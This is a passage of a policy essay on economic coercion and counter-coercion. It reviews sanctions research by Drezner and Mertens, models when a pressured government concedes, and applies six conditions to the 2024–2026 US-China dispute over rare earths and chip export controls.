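France and the United States were allies, which may have made it easier for de Gaulle to give way. Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* opens by contrasting sanctions against an enemy with sanctions against an ally. The sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, more than any other sanctions of the century, yet Iraq would not give up any Kuwaiti territory. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it freeze new settlements in the occupied territories. The economic harm was much smaller, but Israel had agreed to the American terms by August 1992. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir had refused them, but he lost an election, partly because of the dispute, and the new government accepted.

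Drezner's explanation is that governments think about future disputes. A country that expects many more disputes with an opponent worries that giving in now will strengthen the opponent and make its own later threats less believable, so it will accept considerable harm to avoid giving in. The same expectation makes the side applying the pressure more willing to try, even when doing so would hurt it badly. Drezner also considers the difference in how much a breakdown in trade would hurt each side.

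| | Few future disputes expected | Many future disputes expected |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured side would lose far more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Pressured side would lose slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Iraq and Israel differed in many other ways, including what each was asked to give up, so the contrast is weak evidence on its own. But Drezner (1998) also tested the argument statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for it. In counter-coercion, the sender has to decide whether to concede. The argument then implies that Washington and Beijing, which both expect years of rivalry, will offer each other moderate concessions at best.

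Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successes should come at the threat stage. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a country that would rather concede than suffer them should concede before they start. If both governments knew everything about each other and could divide whatever they were disputing as finely as they liked, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions. In practice, some threats fail because governments misjudge each other, doubt each other's promises or quarrel over things they can't divide.

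Researchers easily miss threats that work, because the government that gave in prefers to keep quiet about it. The best-known list of sanctions, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, contained 116 cases and gave a success rate of 34%. Only five of the 116 had ended at the threat stage, and the compilers rated four of those five as complete successes. A later version of the list had five cases of Russian sanctions in the 1990s, with a success rate of 40%. Drezner's search for the same period, which included threats, found 39 cases and a success rate of 59%.

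Drezner tested the idea more thoroughly on American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where threats are better recorded. Many of these disputes ended before the United States carried out its threat, and those produced significantly larger concessions than the disputes in which it did. Drezner argues that security disputes follow the same logic. That may be true, but a fishing rule is easier to give up than a military advantage, so the success rates might differ in security disputes.

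Counter-coercion should be even harder to detect in a sanctions database, because if fear of retaliation stops a sender from acting, there is no sanction or counter-sanction to record. In 2016, the European Union considered sanctions on Russia over its intervention in Syria but decided against them. Mertens (2022), in *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict*, thinks that fear of retaliation was the likely reason.

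### Which targets strike back

Most research on retaliation against sanctions uses the TIES database, which covers 1,412 episodes of threatened or imposed sanctions that began between 1945 and 2005. Peksen and Jeong (2021), in *Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity*, found that targets were more likely to retaliate if they were rich, less democratic or heavily dependent on trade with the sender. Retaliation was also more likely if the sender was poor or the original dispute was over a less important issue.

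Mertens wanted to know how much of this was retaliation, since countries that often quarrel may impose sanctions on each other anyway. He counted each member of a sanctioning coalition separately, which turned the 1,412 episodes into 2,007 pairs of sender and target. He followed each pair for eleven years, from five years before the sender's measure began to five years after. The chance that the target was threatening or imposing sanctions on the sender was about 4% in years when the sender had no measure in place and about 8% in years when it did. On these figures, around half of the apparent retaliation would have happened anyway.

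Senders or coalitions with a smaller economy than the target faced a 13% chance of countermeasures each year, compared with 6% for larger senders. Support from an international organisation, such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, lowered the chance by about five percentage points.

A newer version of the study, Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, uses a stricter definition of countersanctions, counting only those the target actually imposed within 365 days of the sender's first move. The main sample contains 73 of them, 20 against the United States. Mertens first models which threats turn into sanctions and then which sanctions draw a response, because a weak sender that fears retaliation may never go beyond threatening sanctions.

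| Sender's economy | Chance of counter-sanctions without an organisation's support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Mertens thinks an international organisation helps the country imposing sanctions in two ways. It holds that country's coalition together and suggests that more members might join if the target escalates. It also makes the original sanctions look legitimate, so retaliation is harder to justify. In 2015, for instance, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of trade sanctions on the United States over its food-labelling rules. The United States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times as large as theirs combined.

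Causation could run the other way if organisations tend to back sanctions that were already unlikely to provoke retaliation. Mertens tries to rule this out by predicting an organisation's support from the number of organisations the sender belongs to, and his results hardly change. This works only if membership affects retaliation solely by making such support more likely. That is debatable, because a well-connected country may be awkward to retaliate against for other reasons.

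Protection from retaliation does not mean that sanctions will succeed. Drezner (2000) reports in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that repeated tests had found either no link or a negative one between international cooperation and successful sanctions. Mertens cites other studies in which sanctions backed by an organisation worked better, so the form of cooperation may matter.

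None of this is strong evidence about chokepoints, because Mertens measures strength by GDP. On that scale the United States and China are roughly equal, regardless of what they sell to each other. He acknowledges that a chokepoint can give a country more power over a particular partner than its size suggests. The usual measure of trade dependence doesn't help either. It adds the target's imports from the sender to its exports to the sender and divides the total by the target's GDP. It therefore treats a target that imports a lot, and so has much to lose, the same as one that exports a lot and may have something to withhold. It also doesn't account for whether buyers could find the goods elsewhere.

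The studies also do not measure whether retaliation worked. They record that a target imposed sanctions, but not whether it did so to demand relief or simply to punish. The data stop in 2005, five years before Japan's rare-earth dispute with China, and contain few contests between great powers. The Soviet Union appears as a sender of sanctions 28 times, but only twice against the United States.

### When the sender gives way

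Since the data record only whether targets strike back, the question of when striking back works has to start from what each side stands to lose. Suppose that a target stops exporting a metal to the sender. The sender's factories run on their stocks for $S$ months, and a substitute becomes available after $T$ months. In between, the sender loses $h$ a month. If the measure that provoked the cut-off is worth $V$ to the sender, it should give the measure up when

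$$h\,(T-S) > V$$

that is, when the harm between the end of its stocks and the arrival of substitutes exceeds the value of what it would have to give up. The numbers below are purely illustrative. They assume harm of 15 a month (in billions of dollars, say), substitutes after eight months and a measure worth 40.

| Sender's stocks | Months without supply | Total harm | Sender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
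| 2 months | 6 | 90 | Concedes, because 90 is more than 40 |
| 6 months | 2 | 30 | Holds out, because 30 is less than 40 |

The target has the same monopoly and does the same damage each month in both rows, but its counter-coercion fails in the row where the sender has four more months of stock. It stops working once the sender holds about five and a third months of stock. Getting substitutes a month sooner would help the sender exactly as much as storing another month's supply.

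The sum also changes over time. A sender with two months' stock loses nothing until the stock runs out, so it can wait to see whether the target is serious. After that, the harm still to come falls by 15 every month. It drops below 40 a little over five months into the cut-off, and a sender that has held out until then has no further reason to concede, because it can't recover what it has already lost. The target's pressure should therefore work for a little more than three months after the stock runs out.

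In this example, the sender holds out against a demand to drop the whole measure. With six months' stock, it would still accept a smaller demand that meant a loss of 25, because refusing would mean a loss of 30. Export controls are often easy to divide, since a government can license one chip and keep blocking a faster one. A target with a modest counter-chokepoint may do better by asking for a small change.

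Real governments also have to guess what the other side will do. The sender might expect the target to lose its nerve and restore supplies early, or it might suspect that the target will keep withholding them even after a concession. Call the chance of a full cut-off $p$ if the sender stands firm and $r$ if it gives way. Drezner's argument about rivals adds $R$, the harm that the sender expects in later disputes if it backs down now. It should then concede when

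$$(p-r)\,h\,(T-S) > V+R$$

The sender with two months' stock faces harm of 90. If it puts $p$ at 0.9 and $r$ at 0.3, conceding reduces its expected harm by 54. That is enough to justify giving up a measure worth 40, but not if it also expects to lose 20 in later disputes by backing down. If $p$ and $r$ are equal, it has no reason to concede, however severe the cut-off, because its expected harm would be the same either way.

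Counter-coercion also costs the target, which starts losing sales on the first day, while the sender's stocks are still protecting the sender. Suppose that the target loses 3 a month and that the sender would hold out for three months, two on its stocks and one of bargaining. The pressure costs the target 9, which is worthwhile if getting rid of the sender's measure is worth 50 to it. But the sender may retaliate in turn. If it blocks other trade worth 15 a month to the target, three months will cost the target 54, more than the 50 it stands to gain. A side that can answer each step with a more damaging one has what strategists call escalation dominance, and a sender in that position may be able to ignore a counter-threat that would hurt it badly.

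Some targets would retaliate even when their economic losses would outweigh the gains. Mertens points out that leaders who stand up to foreign pressure often gain support at home, and that they may hope to discourage future sanctions. This willingness to retaliate is bad for both economies, but it makes the threat easier to believe.

### Six conditions for a winning counter-threat

These sums suggest six conditions. No single source sets out all six, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

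1. The sender has no quick substitute. This keeps $T$ high. Truman's threat worked on an army that had no other supplier, and Ruggi considers transition the most powerful response to economic pressure in the long run. Japan's experience with rare earths, covered in the previous section, shows how many ways out buyers can find even when one country has nearly all the supply.

2. The cut-off costs the target little. Schelling's rule that a compellent action must be bearable for its author supports this directly, as does Drezner's emphasis on the gap between the two sides' costs. The cost includes the sender's likely retaliation and any customers who never return, as well as the lost sales.

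3. The harm comes fast. Schelling's point about deadlines applies here, since pressure that takes a year to hurt gives the sender a year to adjust. The condition concerns the sender's stocks as much as the good itself. It also limits what the target can ask for. A government can suspend an export rule in a week, but it can't dismantle an industrial policy before its car factories run out of magnets.

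4. The losers have influence in the sender's country. The formula treats the sender as one actor, although a government may care more about 15 billion dollars lost by a few large employers than about the same sum spread over everyone. The evidence for this condition is the thinnest. In 2012 China suspended the purchase of 45 Airbus planes worth $14 billion in protest at an EU carbon charge on foreign flights, and the EU suspended the charge the next year. But 26 countries had threatened countermeasures, so the part that Airbus played is unclear. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, offer some indirect support. In their model a powerful country can gain by pressing foreign firms instead of their government, because firms take less account of what giving in does to the rest of their economy. Firms short of a metal might lobby for a concession for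 the same reason. Governments can resist lobbies, however. President George H. W. Bush withheld the loan guarantees from Israel against the wishes of one of the strongest lobbies in Washington.

5. The target has machinery to switch supply on and off. Schelling requires that the action be one that its author can stop or reverse. Besides the legal authority over suppliers that Farrell and Newman describe, the target therefore needs officials who can catch smugglers and a way to let shipments through again quickly. Liu and Mertens, in *The Target Strikes Back*, note that China and Russia both adopted sanctions laws in 2021. Export licences suit the purpose well, because officials can approve more or fewer of them from week to week.

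6. The sender believes that the target will restore supply. In the formula this means a low $r$, and it is Schelling's assurance in another form. A target that has kept earlier bargains has an advantage. Unacknowledged sanctions like the ones described in *Just Do It* are a poor fit, because a government can't easily promise to lift a restriction that it says doesn't exist. The machinery in the fifth condition makes this one harder to meet, since a government that can turn supply back on in a day can also turn it off again.

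The six conditions describe the weight of the threat but not what the sender would have to give up. A counter-threat could meet all six and still fail if the sender considered its measure vital or was determined not to back down before a rival.

The most serious objection to the list is that it is hard to test. A sender that could see beforehand that its target met all six conditions would probably not adopt the measure, so the clearest successes of counter-coercion would be missing from the historical record. In the disputes that do appear, the sender either thought it could withstand the target's response or misjudged it. It may not have known how little metal its own manufacturers had in stock, or may not have expected the target to retaliate. The sender's surprise may decide those disputes more than any of the six conditions.

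Hindsight makes this worse because each condition is a matter of degree. Someone who knows that a counter-threat failed can nearly always find a condition that the target didn't quite meet. A fair test would be based on what was known about stocks, substitutes and costs before the dispute ended, and on what the sender believed about them at the start.

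## The United States and China, December 2024 to December 2026

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and of more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 companies on the entity list. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. Within a week, China's market regulator also reopened its review of Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which it had approved in 2020. Nvidia had promised at the time to keep supplying Chinese customers. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, points out that American export controls later made that promise impossible to keep.

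China made no public demand when it banned the mineral exports, so the ban looks more like punishment than counter-coercion. Washington kept its new controls, and American buyers still got gallium through other countries. The speed of China's reply was typical. Luck and Gray examined four exchanges between August 2020 and February 2025 in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* and concluded that China's export controls had largely developed in response to American ones, often within days. Their four cases don't show how often China let an American measure pass without a reply.

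### China's export-control law

China could reply in a day because it had spent several years preparing the legal powers. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government restrict exports on national security grounds and retaliate against other countries' controls. The law also covers re-exports from third countries of goods that contain controlled Chinese components. Detailed regulations for dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the mineral ban. The control list has close to 700 items, and the Commerce Ministry can add any unlisted item it suspects of having a military end use.

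Other laws apply to companies rather than goods. The unreliable entity list, which can bar a foreign firm from trading with China or investing there, grew from fewer than ten names in 2024 to more than 50 by mid-2025. A decree of April 2026 also allows Beijing to freeze the assets and restrict the trade of foreign organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial measures. A data-centre company in Singapore that turned away Chinese customers to satisfy Washington could in principle face penalties in China.

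In their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argued that the United States was discovering what it is like to be the target of methods it had long used on others. They also thought that Washington was weakening the agencies it needed for economic conflict while Beijing was building up its own.

### Magnets, software and the June 2025 deal

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing dysprosium or terbium. Exporters needed a separate licence for each shipment to any country, and officials could refuse without giving a reason. Both governments repeatedly raised tariffs that month, to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American goods.

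Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week that month, Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. The licence rule covered orders from Japan and Europe too, although neither was part of the dispute.

The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. American officials understood that China would also lift its other countermeasures, but licences for magnets remained slow, and Trump accused China of breaking the agreement. At the end of May the Commerce Department responded to the magnet chokepoint with another, restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. The software order went to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the three companies that dominate the market.

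Negotiators settled this part of the dispute in London in June. China approved more magnet licences, and by early July the Commerce Department had lifted the software restrictions. Synopsys was waiting for Chinese approval to buy the engineering-software company Ansys. According to Kumar, China's regulator cleared that merger only after Washington eased the restrictions.

Nvidia's H20 chip is a harder case to interpret. Nvidia designed it to stay just within earlier American limits. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the chips were part of the trade deal on magnets. But Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so it is doubtful that regaining access to it was one of Beijing's main aims.

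### The October controls and the truce

At the end of September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the entity list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China replied on 9 October with its widest controls so far. It added five more rare earths to its licensing system and restricted exports of mining, refining and magnet-making technology. It also claimed authority over goods made entirely abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Under that rule, Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether foreign companies could get the materials for making advanced chips.

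Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and American share prices fell sharply. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and reduced its tariffs by ten percentage points. China suspended the October controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also promised to buy American soybeans.

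Each government gave up its newest measures and kept most of the older ones. China kept its ban on mineral sales to the American military and its April licensing system, though it promised broader licences for American buyers. The United States kept its controls on chipmaking equipment. The White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but Kumar found the Nvidia case still open in September 2026.

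After the truce, Washington allowed sales of a better chip, Nvidia's H200. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A rule in January 2026 let officials consider applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By 11 May they had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. That figure comes from a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Far fewer chips may have reached China, because approval did not guarantee a sale. Nvidia described its H200 shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped.

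### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export controls on chips leave a gap, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips.

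On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI developers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

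The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen that week but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

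Both governments had already agreed in September to extend the truce by two months, cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and hold talks on AI, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027 on 9 November, a week before the new American rule, so the extension can't have been a response to the rule. The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to expire separately, on 27 November. Beijing's decision on that suspension was the first real test of its warning, because the American rule was by then in force. On 24 November Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

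The United States has suspended the subsidiaries rule but not repealed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Unless the bureau acts again, the rule will then come back into force. Each side can therefore restore a major restriction in January by letting a suspension expire.

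Congress may restrict chip sales to China by law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip restrictions for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December. Officials already refuse to license Blackwell sales to China, but they can change that policy in a negotiation. If Congress writes the ban into law, the president will have much less to offer.

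### Which American controls moved

The table lists the main American controls in the dispute. The last column is a judgement about how much China's control of minerals affected the result.

| American control | What happened | Part played by Chinese minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Restricted in May 2025, freed by early July | Large, though the dispute over magnets had also caused the restriction |
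| Nvidia's H20 | Halted in April 2025, allowed in July | Uncertain |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | In force for six weeks, then suspended | Large |
| H200 and similar chips | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Probably small |
| Worldwide licensing of AI chips (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Dropped in May 2025, mostly rescinded in November 2026 | Probably small; companies and allies had objected |
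| Blackwell-class chips | Still barred | None visible |
| High-bandwidth memory | Still controlled | None visible |
| Chipmaking equipment | Still controlled | None visible |
| Renting chips in foreign data centres | Tightened in November 2026 | Perhaps some delay |

The controls that Washington eased were mostly recent or covered older chips. The software restriction lasted about five weeks, and lifting it only returned Washington to its position in early May. The concession on the subsidiaries rule was larger, because the rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through their subsidiaries and officials had intended to keep it.

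Controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run than controls on chips, because a country with the machines can make its own chips instead of depending on next year's licences. In the formula from the previous section, equipment controls have a high $V$, the value to the sender of keeping its measure, and the harm from a few months without magnets may not outweigh it. China did want some of the remaining controls eased. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were asking for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, and Washington does not appear to have agreed.

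American controls on chipmaking equipment may soon tighten. The MATCH Act, another bill in Congress, would extend them to foreign companies such as ASML. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and that nobody should impose them on others. Resistance from America's allies now seems to be a bigger obstacle to tighter equipment controls than anything China has threatened.

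### Applying the six conditions

China used two counter-chokepoints against the same country within five months, and only one of them brought concessions. This allows a rough comparison.

| Condition | Gallium and germanium ban, December 2024 | Rare-earth licensing, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No quick substitute | Weak: metal kept arriving through other countries | Strong: almost no other source of the heavier rare earths |
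| Low cost to China | Strong: a tiny trade | Fairly strong: a small trade, but the United States hit back with its own restrictions |
| Fast harm | Weak: no major stoppages | Strong: car plants stopped within two months |
| Influential losers | Weak: scattered buyers, mostly out of public view | Strong: car manufacturers and their suppliers |
| Machinery to switch supply | Weak: applied to one destination | Strong: a licence for every shipment to every country |
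| Believable promise to restore supply | Absent: no public offer | Partial: licences resumed slowly, after a dispute about what China had promised |

The fifth row may show the biggest difference. A ban on sales to one country is hard to enforce because traders elsewhere can resell the metal. Kumar criticises China's licensing system for also restricting countries that had no dispute with Beijing. The criticism is fair, but that broad reach also stopped Americans from buying magnets through Japan or Germany. China lost some goodwill in both countries as a result, which belongs under the second condition.

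The October 2025 controls worked almost entirely as a threat. China suspended the rule on five additional rare earths the day before it was due to take effect, and the rule on foreign-made goods was not due until December. Yet the controls led the United States to suspend its subsidiaries rule, the clearest American concession of the dispute. This fits Drezner's argument that most successes come before anyone carries out the threat. American officials had seen factories stop in May, so they had good reason to take the October threat seriously.

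The comparison has weaknesses. President Biden had only seven weeks left in office when China imposed the first ban, so he had little time or reason to bargain. Trump also cared more about trade and was more willing to bargain away export controls. And anyone who fills in such a table today already knows how each case ended. A carmaker could have told the government before April how many weeks of magnets it had in stock, but few people in Washington seem to have asked.

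The sixth condition has become harder to judge since the truce. China has kept the main part of the bargain by renewing its suspensions on time and letting most mineral trade resume. But it renewed them for only two months at a time, and it can say that Washington did the same with the subsidiaries rule. An American official considering a concession in December 2026 would expect China to restore supply but keep the power to stop it again.

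### Rival explanations for the American concessions

Many accounts say that China's rare earth restrictions forced Washington to retreat. Kumar writes that Chinese mineral restrictions eventually forced the United States to negotiate. The timing supports this, at least for the two concessions in which Washington relaxed an export control in direct exchange for minerals. But the dispute also involved tariffs, share prices, soybeans and Nvidia's interests, and each may explain part of the outcome.

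Pressure from financial markets is a good explanation for some of the tariff decisions. In April 2025 Trump paused the highest tariffs on most countries after investors sold American government bonds heavily, but he kept raising those on China. The same worries may have contributed to the later reduction in tariffs on China. Markets are a less convincing explanation for the retreat on export controls. Investors had little reason to care about sales of design software to China, and share prices fell on 10 October after Trump threatened tariffs in response to the rare-earth rules. In that case, China's pressure probably reached Washington partly through the markets.

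Farm exports are a stronger rival explanation for Washington's concessions. China stopped buying American soybeans during 2025, which hurt farmers in states that had voted for Trump. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Weaponizing Interdependence* attributes Washington's decision to reduce tariffs and narrow its export restrictions to both this pressure and the mineral controls. It also notes that China held back farm purchases in Trump's first term, but Kumar describes China as having given in to American demands in that dispute, in 2018. China put pressure on farmers both times but used large-scale mineral controls only in the second dispute, which ended better for China. This suggests that the mineral controls contributed to the better result, though China had also become less dependent on American buyers and technology in between.

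Nvidia's lobbying explains the chip approvals better than it explains other events in this period. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that American firms should be allowed to compete in China, and he met Trump shortly before the H20 decision. Lutnick's statement that the sale was part of a bargain for magnets is evidence against this explanation, but he had a reason to present it that way, because critics were attacking the sale as a gift to a rival. Both explanations could be true, since Trump could have already wanted to sell the chips and still presented the sale as a concession to get magnets in return.

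Trump approved H200 exports to China five weeks after the truce. By then, China had suspended its October controls and wasn't visibly threatening to restore them over that chip. Trump had his own reasons to approve the exports, including the 25% share of the proceeds. Some officials were eager too. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, reports that the head of the export-control office pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Wanting to keep the truce going may have contributed, but it is hard to find evidence that China's leverage over minerals was necessary for the approval.

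None of these rival explanations accounts well for the suspension of the subsidiaries rule. Soybean farmers had no stake in it, and Trump's administration had issued it only a month before the truce. American exporters disliked having to trace their customers' owners, and some surely lobbied against the rule. But they would have had the same complaint if China had done nothing, and the suspension was part of a deal in which China gave up its October controls. The case that China's mineral controls caused a concession is strongest for this rule, reasonable for the software restrictions, unclear for the H20 and weak for the H200.

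### The argument over escalation dominance

In April 2025, before any car plant had stopped, Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, argued in *Trade Wars Are Easy to Lose* that China had escalation dominance over the United States. He disagreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had said that China held a losing hand because it sold far more to the United States than it bought. In 2024 the United States imported about $463 billion of goods and services from China and exported about $199 billion. If trade stops, China loses money, while the United States loses goods that it needs and can't quickly make. A government can replace lost income by spending more at home or finding other customers, but it can't create missing parts by spending.

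The argument holds best for goods with no other supplier. Most of the $463 billion was in goods such as toys, clothes and furniture, which other countries also make. The size of the trade deficit is therefore a poor measure of how much either country can hurt the other, since a country could run a surplus without controlling any chokepoint.

Fishman's tests for a chokepoint suggest that Washington lost the 2025 exchange with China because it chose a weak weapon. It began with tariffs, which restrict access to the US consumer market, and that market fails his first test because China could sell elsewhere. The United States had stronger weapons in chip software, equipment and finance, but used them briefly or not at all. Kumar illustrates the financial weapon with a case from 2024, when Western governments threatened penalties against foreign banks that served sanctioned Russian companies.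 Chinese banks stopped handling payments for those companies, and Chinese and Russian firms had difficulty settling their trade for almost a year.

This reply is persuasive that the United States could take a more damaging step, but less persuasive that it would be willing to, and escalation dominance requires both. Cutting China off from the dollar completely would also hurt American companies and allies, and Beijing knows that. According to the CFR essay, finance would probably give Washington less leverage over China than people assume, because China pays for its industry out of its own savings.

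In 2025 China seems to have had the advantage at the levels of pressure that both governments were willing to reach. It could stop American car production with little harm to itself, and Washington had no equally fast response that it wanted to keep using. But the evidence doesn't show that China could answer every American step with a more damaging one. The United States never tested its strongest measures, and its restrictions on design software did lead to an exchange in which it received magnets. Such a broad Chinese advantage would also make it hard to explain why Washington felt able to tighten chip controls in November 2026.

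### Why counter-leverage is not a veto

The November rule threatened a large part of China's future computing power. Washington issued it even though China still held all the minerals that had brought concessions a year earlier and could restore its suspended controls within weeks by letting the suspensions expire. This suggests that counter-leverage does not work as a veto.

A counter-threat raises the expected harm from a new control, but a government may still impose it. In terms of the earlier formula, this can happen when the control's political value rises above the expected harm. Something like this seems to have happened in November. The president's party had just lost the midterm elections. Huang had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but was back in his job before the end of the month. Members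 of Congress wanted to know why the government had not acted sooner. The rule came from outside the usual office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Fear of China's reaction may still have delayed the US move to block its indirect access to chips. Trump suggested that Lutnick had perhaps held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The remark is not strong evidence, since Trump was defending Lutnick after Bessent had criticised him for being slow. If it is true, Chinese renters kept access to the chips for months longer because an American official worried about retaliation, a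 kind of success for China that most studies of sanctions would miss.

China's leverage may also have limited the rule's scope. Washington did not revive the subsidiaries rule or withdraw the case-by-case policy on the H200, either of which would have breached the truce more directly. Bessent said a few days later that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. American officials could say they had only closed a loophole in an existing control. Beijing did not accept that description, but it had less to retaliate against than if Washington had openly withdrawn from the truce.

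China had also let smaller measures pass. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened another part of its chip controls. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry urged the department to correct its "erroneous practices", but the truce survived. American officials could reasonably have concluded that Beijing would object to the November rule and do little else, at least for a while.

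### Three readings of China's restraint

China extended the suspension of its gallium ban three days before the 27 November expiry. Letting the suspension lapse would have been the easiest way to retaliate, because the ban would have returned without a new announcement. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) collects several explanations from officials and analysts, which fit three different accounts of Beijing's position.

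China may be waiting. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was having "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it could still act later. The American rule gives it a reason to wait. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and nobody will know how much computing power China will lose until officials start granting or refusing those licences. The extension of the ban's suspension is also short, whereas a government that had given up on retaliation could have suspended the ban for another year. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while it "retains a re-escalation switch".

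Another possibility is that China is in a weak position to retaliate. Retaliation would probably bring back the American tariffs and the subsidiaries rule, and could end China's remaining chance of buying H200s. Xi is preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027 and has domestic reasons to want calm relations with the United States. Gallium was also a poor weapon for this dispute, since the ban had done little damage the first time. The October 2025 rare-earth controls were a stronger option, but Beijing had already committed to suspending them until January. On this reading, China's threat of retaliation works well against measures that would hurt China immediately, but less well against a slow restriction that isn't worth a trade war.

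Alternatively, Beijing may have been fairly satisfied. The remote-access rule was bad news, but the tariffs had come down and the subsidiaries rule was still suspended. Trump had also lobbied for Huang's return to Nvidia. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for the Chinese, because Huang is one of the strongest American supporters of selling them chips. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which would be unusual during a confrontation. However, no evidence connects these events, and China had probably planned the extension before Huang came back.

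China should go on renewing its suspensions if it is acting from weakness or satisfaction, whereas a patient China would stop if the damage turned out to be serious. The next few months should help to separate these three readings. China's October 2025 controls and the American subsidiaries rule are both due to return around 10 January, and the gallium ban on 27 January, all before the 90-day deadline for data centres has passed. Another short extension in January would therefore be consistent with all three readings. If China renewed again after Washington had refused licences to large data centres, or after Congress had put the Blackwell ban into law, patience would become a hard explanation to believe.

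## Other cases of counter-pressure, including those that failed

The American concessions of 2025 came from a single dispute, and President Trump was unusually willing to bargain with export controls. Other disputes give some idea of how much the result depended on him. In five of them, governments answered pressure with their own, and the results varied widely. In two more, the side under pressure had some leverage but didn't use it.

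### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

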